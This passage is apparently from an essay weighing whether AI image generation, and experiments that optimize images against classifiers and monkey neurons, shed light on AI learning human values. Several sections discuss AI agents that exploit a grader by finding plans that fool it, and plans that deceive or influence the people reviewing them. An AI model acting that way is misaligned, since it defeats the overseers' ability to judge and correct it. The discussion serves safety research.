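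One critic replied that planning doesn't have to work like this. An AI could plan with a diffusion model that has learned what realistic sequences of events look like, while a second network steers it towards good outcomes. More training would then make the plans more realistic, not more extreme. The critic thought a grotesque face was the wrong comparison for the danger, because it corresponds to an unrealistic plan, which would fail. A dangerous plan would be more like a very realistic picture of a corpse when the request was for a happy person. To avoid this, developers would keep improving the judge along with the planner instead of leaving the judge frozen.

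This fits the evidence from images fairly well. When a generator limits the search, failures usually look natural but show the wrong thing, such as a BigGAN image of a dog that gets a high CLIP score for "cat". The claim that unrealistic plans are harmless seems weaker, because a plan can do a lot of damage before it fails. The same critic noted that giving the judge more weight in a diffusion planner produces plans that score higher but are less realistic.

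A commenter on the other side thought that staying close to p(x) favours typical results over good ones. This hardly matters for faces, since photographs contain plenty of them. But a very good future might look unlike the present, and the plans leading to it might be unlike anything people have tried. Erdil made a similar point about systems that learn which actions people would take. Such a system wouldn't propose plans that people couldn't have thought of, and it would copy their mistakes.

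The same commenter suggested training a diffusion model on all kinds of images except faces, then using a classifier to guide it towards faces. The commenter predicted that good faces would be very hard or impossible to get, and that the results would often look nightmarish. The guidance experiments by Dhariwal and Nichol, Dinh and colleagues, and Vaeth and colleagues don't settle whether this prediction is right, because they steered towards classes that were in the diffusion model's training data.

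### Agents that don't maximize an evaluation

Grace also doubts that useful AI systems will be maximizers. She describes "weak pseudo-agents", which tend to bring about a goal without looking for every possible way to achieve it. Her example is a household robot built from a huge number of reflexes, such as moving north when it is in the hallway. It could tidy a house reliably without ever searching for a strange new way to get a high tidiness score. If maximizers often do things their users didn't want, customers have a reason to prefer something less extreme, much as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

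The alignment researcher Alex Turner makes a different argument in *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading* (2022). He objects to designs in which one part of an AI proposes plans and another part, a grader, scores them. For example, developers who want diamonds might train a grader to estimate how many diamonds a plan will produce. An agent that maximizes the grader's output is pursuing high estimates, which it can get by finding plans that fool the grader. An optimizer does much the same thing when it changes an image to raise a classifier's score.

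Turner thinks an agent's own values work differently. He calls them shards, meaning learned influences on decisions that become active in particular situations. A person who likes candy often makes decisions that lead to candy, but doesn't search all possible experiences for the one that would trigger that liking most strongly. The values guide the search rather than being its target, so they don't have to produce sensible results for every possible input.

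An agent that can think about its own thinking would have a reason not to look for inputs that fool its values. If it values learning, for example, a plan that only seems to involve a lot of learning would leave it with less actual learning.

One reply accepted the distinction but was not reassured by it. An agent with shards may not try to trick a grader, but its shards may differ from what the developers intended, and a capable agent will still work hard to change the world to suit them. Anyone who prefers Turner's design has to show that this danger is smaller than the danger of a fooled grader. This seems right, and we can't learn from optimized images which danger is greater. The programs that make them only maximize a score, so an image that fools the scorer counts as a success. The images are good evidence about agents that maximize a grader's output, but little evidence about agents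 built the way Turner describes.

Another commenter questioned whether an aligned AI needs a judge that can withstand an arbitrarily capable adversary, and read Grace as making no such claim. On this reading, the faces show that a network can learn a complicated concept without leaving out anything important. That can be enough for ordinary uses, since a classifier can sort photographs well even though someone could construct static that fools it. How robust a judge must be depends on how strong a search it faces, and nobody has a good estimate of this for future AI systems.

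### Faces are easy to check and cheap to get wrong

Fernandez liked Grace's argument but later saw a different weakness in it. People can tell almost perfectly whether a picture looks like a human face, but they are much worse at telling whether a complicated plan will turn out well. A plan can look excellent to everyone who reviews it and still be bad, while it is hard to imagine a picture that looks like a face to everyone but isn't a picture of one.

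A network trained to judge what people value learns from examples that people have judged. If some of those judgements are wrong, the network may learn to predict what people will approve of, which isn't always what is good for them. Erdil and Fernandez connected this to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get an AI to report what it knows about a situation when people can't check it for themselves.

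In nearly all the experiments with optimized images, a person could see within seconds that the "bell pepper" was noise or the octopus had too many arms, though automatic judges such as DeQA missed many deformed objects. If the output were a plan for an economy, a quick look might not reveal the problem, so the image experiments probably make overoptimization seem easier to detect than it would be for plans.

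Erdil was also concerned about how much harm a mistake could do, and drew on the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's distinction between low-stakes and high-stakes learning. If an image generator makes a bad face, the user deletes it, and the developers can use it to improve the next version. Today's face generators are good partly because of many rounds of such corrections. If a single mistake could be catastrophic, developers can't wait for it to happen and then retrain. Good average performance also doesn't limit how much damage the worst case can do.

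This is a serious objection to treating good faces as evidence about powerful AI, but it applies to high-stakes decisions in particular. An AI that makes many small, reversible decisions could learn from its errors much as an image generator does. Grace also describes how the world might look if small errors in an AI's values turn out to be harmless. That world has many AI systems, none with exactly the goals its developers wanted, and events are not obviously less in line with human goals than when people were in charge. She presents this only as a possibility, and notes that nobody knows how close to human values an AI's values would have to be for it to happen.

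People also disagreed about what it means to learn values. Several said they had never doubted that an advanced AI would understand human values, and that the hard part is making it care about them. Others replied that earlier writing had treated understanding as part of the problem too, because developers need a good model of values early enough to build it into the AI's goals. Pictures of faces are relevant only to this second argument. They show that networks can learn a complicated human concept from examples well before they become dangerous, but they can't show whether an AI would act on what it has learned, because a face generator has no goals.

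### How far the analogy with images goes

The analogy holds best for the general mechanism, which doesn't depend on pixels. Training checks a judge's scores on a set of examples, and a strong search can end at an input unlike any of them. The linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues, in which many small gains add up, works for any judge whose input has many parts that the search can change separately.

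Preference scorers for images come closest to a judge of what people value, because they learn from people's choices and their target is a matter of taste. Heavy tuning against them damaged pictures, which is direct evidence, though only for pictures, that a judge trained on human preferences can reward things people don't prefer.

The analogy is much less secure for plans. An image optimizer can set every pixel freely, while a plan has to work in the real world, which rules out many strange possibilities. But a plan can influence the people who evaluate it, and an image can't change a frozen classifier. We therefore can't tell from images alone whether plans would be easier or harder to keep safe.

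A future judge of plans may also work differently from a classifier or CLIP, which produces its score in a single pass through the network. It might reason at length, request more information, or refuse to score something unfamiliar. Experiments on ordinary classifiers don't show how well these approaches would work.

### Searching for images that excite a neuron

The dispute also raised the question of whether human perception would do any better. One commenter suspected that an image optimized for a particular person's face-detecting circuits would look very strange too. The commenter suggested that cartoon faces, with their exaggerated features, may already be a mild example.

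Nobody can backpropagate through a living brain, but a program can search without gradients. Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, did this with neurons in the inferotemporal cortex of macaque monkeys, a brain area that is important for recognizing objects. The search works as follows:

1. A generator turns a set of latent codes into images.
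2. The monkey looks at the images while electrodes record how strongly the chosen neuron fires.
3. A genetic algorithm uses the firing rates as scores and makes new codes from the ones that did best.
4. The generator turns the new codes into images, and the cycle repeats.

The evolved images made the neurons fire more than large numbers of natural images did. The neurons' responses to new images also depended on how similar those images were to the evolved ones. This suggests the search found features the neurons respond to generally, not just a trick that works in one picture.

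*XDream* (2020), which presents the search method in more detail, argues that neuroscientists who test only hand-picked images may miss what a neuron responds to most. Researchers have since used the method on face-selective neurons and found images that excited the neurons about as much as faces did. These images are probably the closest anyone has come to a maximally face-like image for a biological face detector. The search found none that excited them much more than faces did, but it was much weaker than the searches a computer can run against a frozen network.

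The difference in strength is large. In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* (2026), the monkeys saw each image for 100 milliseconds, with a 150-millisecond gap after each. At that rate of four images per second, showing a million would take 69 hours without a break. Recording sessions are far shorter, so no neuron has been tested with anything like the best-of-a-million search in the example above.

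That experiment also ran two searches at once for the same neuron, one with BigGAN, which produces pictures of objects, and one with DeePSim, whose pictures look more like textures. As in searches against a classifier, each image therefore depends on both what the neuron responds to most strongly and what the generator can draw, so the search may never try static.

### Using a network to control neurons

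A model of the neurons makes the search faster. Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, studied V4 in monkeys, a visual area midway along the pathway from the eye to object recognition. They trained a model to predict how V4 sites would respond to an image, optimized new images against the model, and showed those images to the monkeys.

*How well do models of visual cortex generalize* describes the recordings, in which three macaques viewed 640 grey-scale images. Each image showed one of 64 objects at a random position, size and angle in front of an unrelated natural background. The monkeys saw each image 31 to 51 times, and the researchers averaged the firing rates from 70 to 170 milliseconds after it appeared. For each recording site, they built a model that predicted the site's response from AlexNet's internal activations. They then made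 pixel patterns that the models predicted would drive a chosen site very strongly.

The patterns pushed activity at the targeted sites beyond naturally occurring levels, as the models had predicted. In a second test, Bashivan and colleagues tried to control the activity of whole groups of sites independently, with considerable but imperfect success.

The design resembles a test with a held-out judge, because the images were optimized against an artificial model and its high predictions were then checked against real neurons. If the patterns had exploited only quirks of AlexNet, the neurons should not have responded so strongly. So at least some of what looks like an artefact of optimization is a real property that the network and the brain share.

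*Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images* (2023) applied a similar idea to people. The researchers averaged models of eight people's brains and used the result to rank 72,000 photographs by how strongly each should activate a particular brain region. They picked the top 40 and also made synthetic images with a generator. The measured brain activity agreed well with their targets. Choosing from real photographs is also a search for high scores, but it can't return static because the collection contains none.

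None of these experiments shows that a brain makes the same mistakes as a classifier. A classifier's "bell pepper" score is supposed to indicate a bell pepper, so a high score for static is an error. A V4 neuron has no such label. When an image makes one fire unusually strongly, people who see the image don't necessarily mistake it for something else, because perception depends on many neurons together. To find out whether people make comparable mistakes, researchers have to ask them what they see.

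### Small changes that shift what people see

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) did this in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They altered photographs to fool ten image classifiers at once, after adding a processing step to the classifiers that imitates early human vision. Each pixel value could change by up to 32 out of 255, which is visible on a screen but small compared with the contrast in a photograph. Participants saw each picture for less than a tenth of a second, followed by a pattern that interrupted further processing, and then chose between two categories.

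In one version, the photograph belonged to neither category. If the options were "spider" and "snake", for example, the change pushed the classifiers towards one of them, and people chose that one more often than chance. In another version, the changes made people more likely to get a picture wrong, but the same pattern of changes turned upside down caused fewer errors. This suggests that the content of the changes, and not just the loss of picture quality, affected people's choices.

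The short viewing time leaves open whether people are vulnerable only at a glance. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit. They showed people two altered versions of the same photograph and asked, for instance, which one looked more like a cat. People picked the version altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 out of 255. The effect was small, and the task forced people to choose even if they saw no difference. But a change of this size can make an ordinary classifier switch to a wrong label with high confidence.

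Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) got much stronger effects in *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*. Small image changes designed with ordinary networks left people's answers stable, but changes within the same limits designed with adversarially trained networks often altered which category people reported. The researchers could also steer the answers towards a category of their choice. This fits the finding that adversarially trained classifiers have gradients that look meaningful to people.

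If a program gives a photograph of a dog some visible features of a cat, people who label it "cat" may be giving a reasonable answer. We can call it an error because we know what the original photograph showed. Errors about values are harder to identify, because there may be no original label to compare with, and people's considered judgement is usually the standard that the learned judge is supposed to match.

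These studies make it hard to argue that human perception is immune to optimization. They also suggest that people are much harder to mislead than ordinary classifiers, at least with very small changes. But the programs optimized the images against networks, within a fixed limit, and people saw only the results. An unlimited search against one person would need that person to score millions of images as a frozen network can, without getting tired, remembering earlier ones or becoming suspicious.
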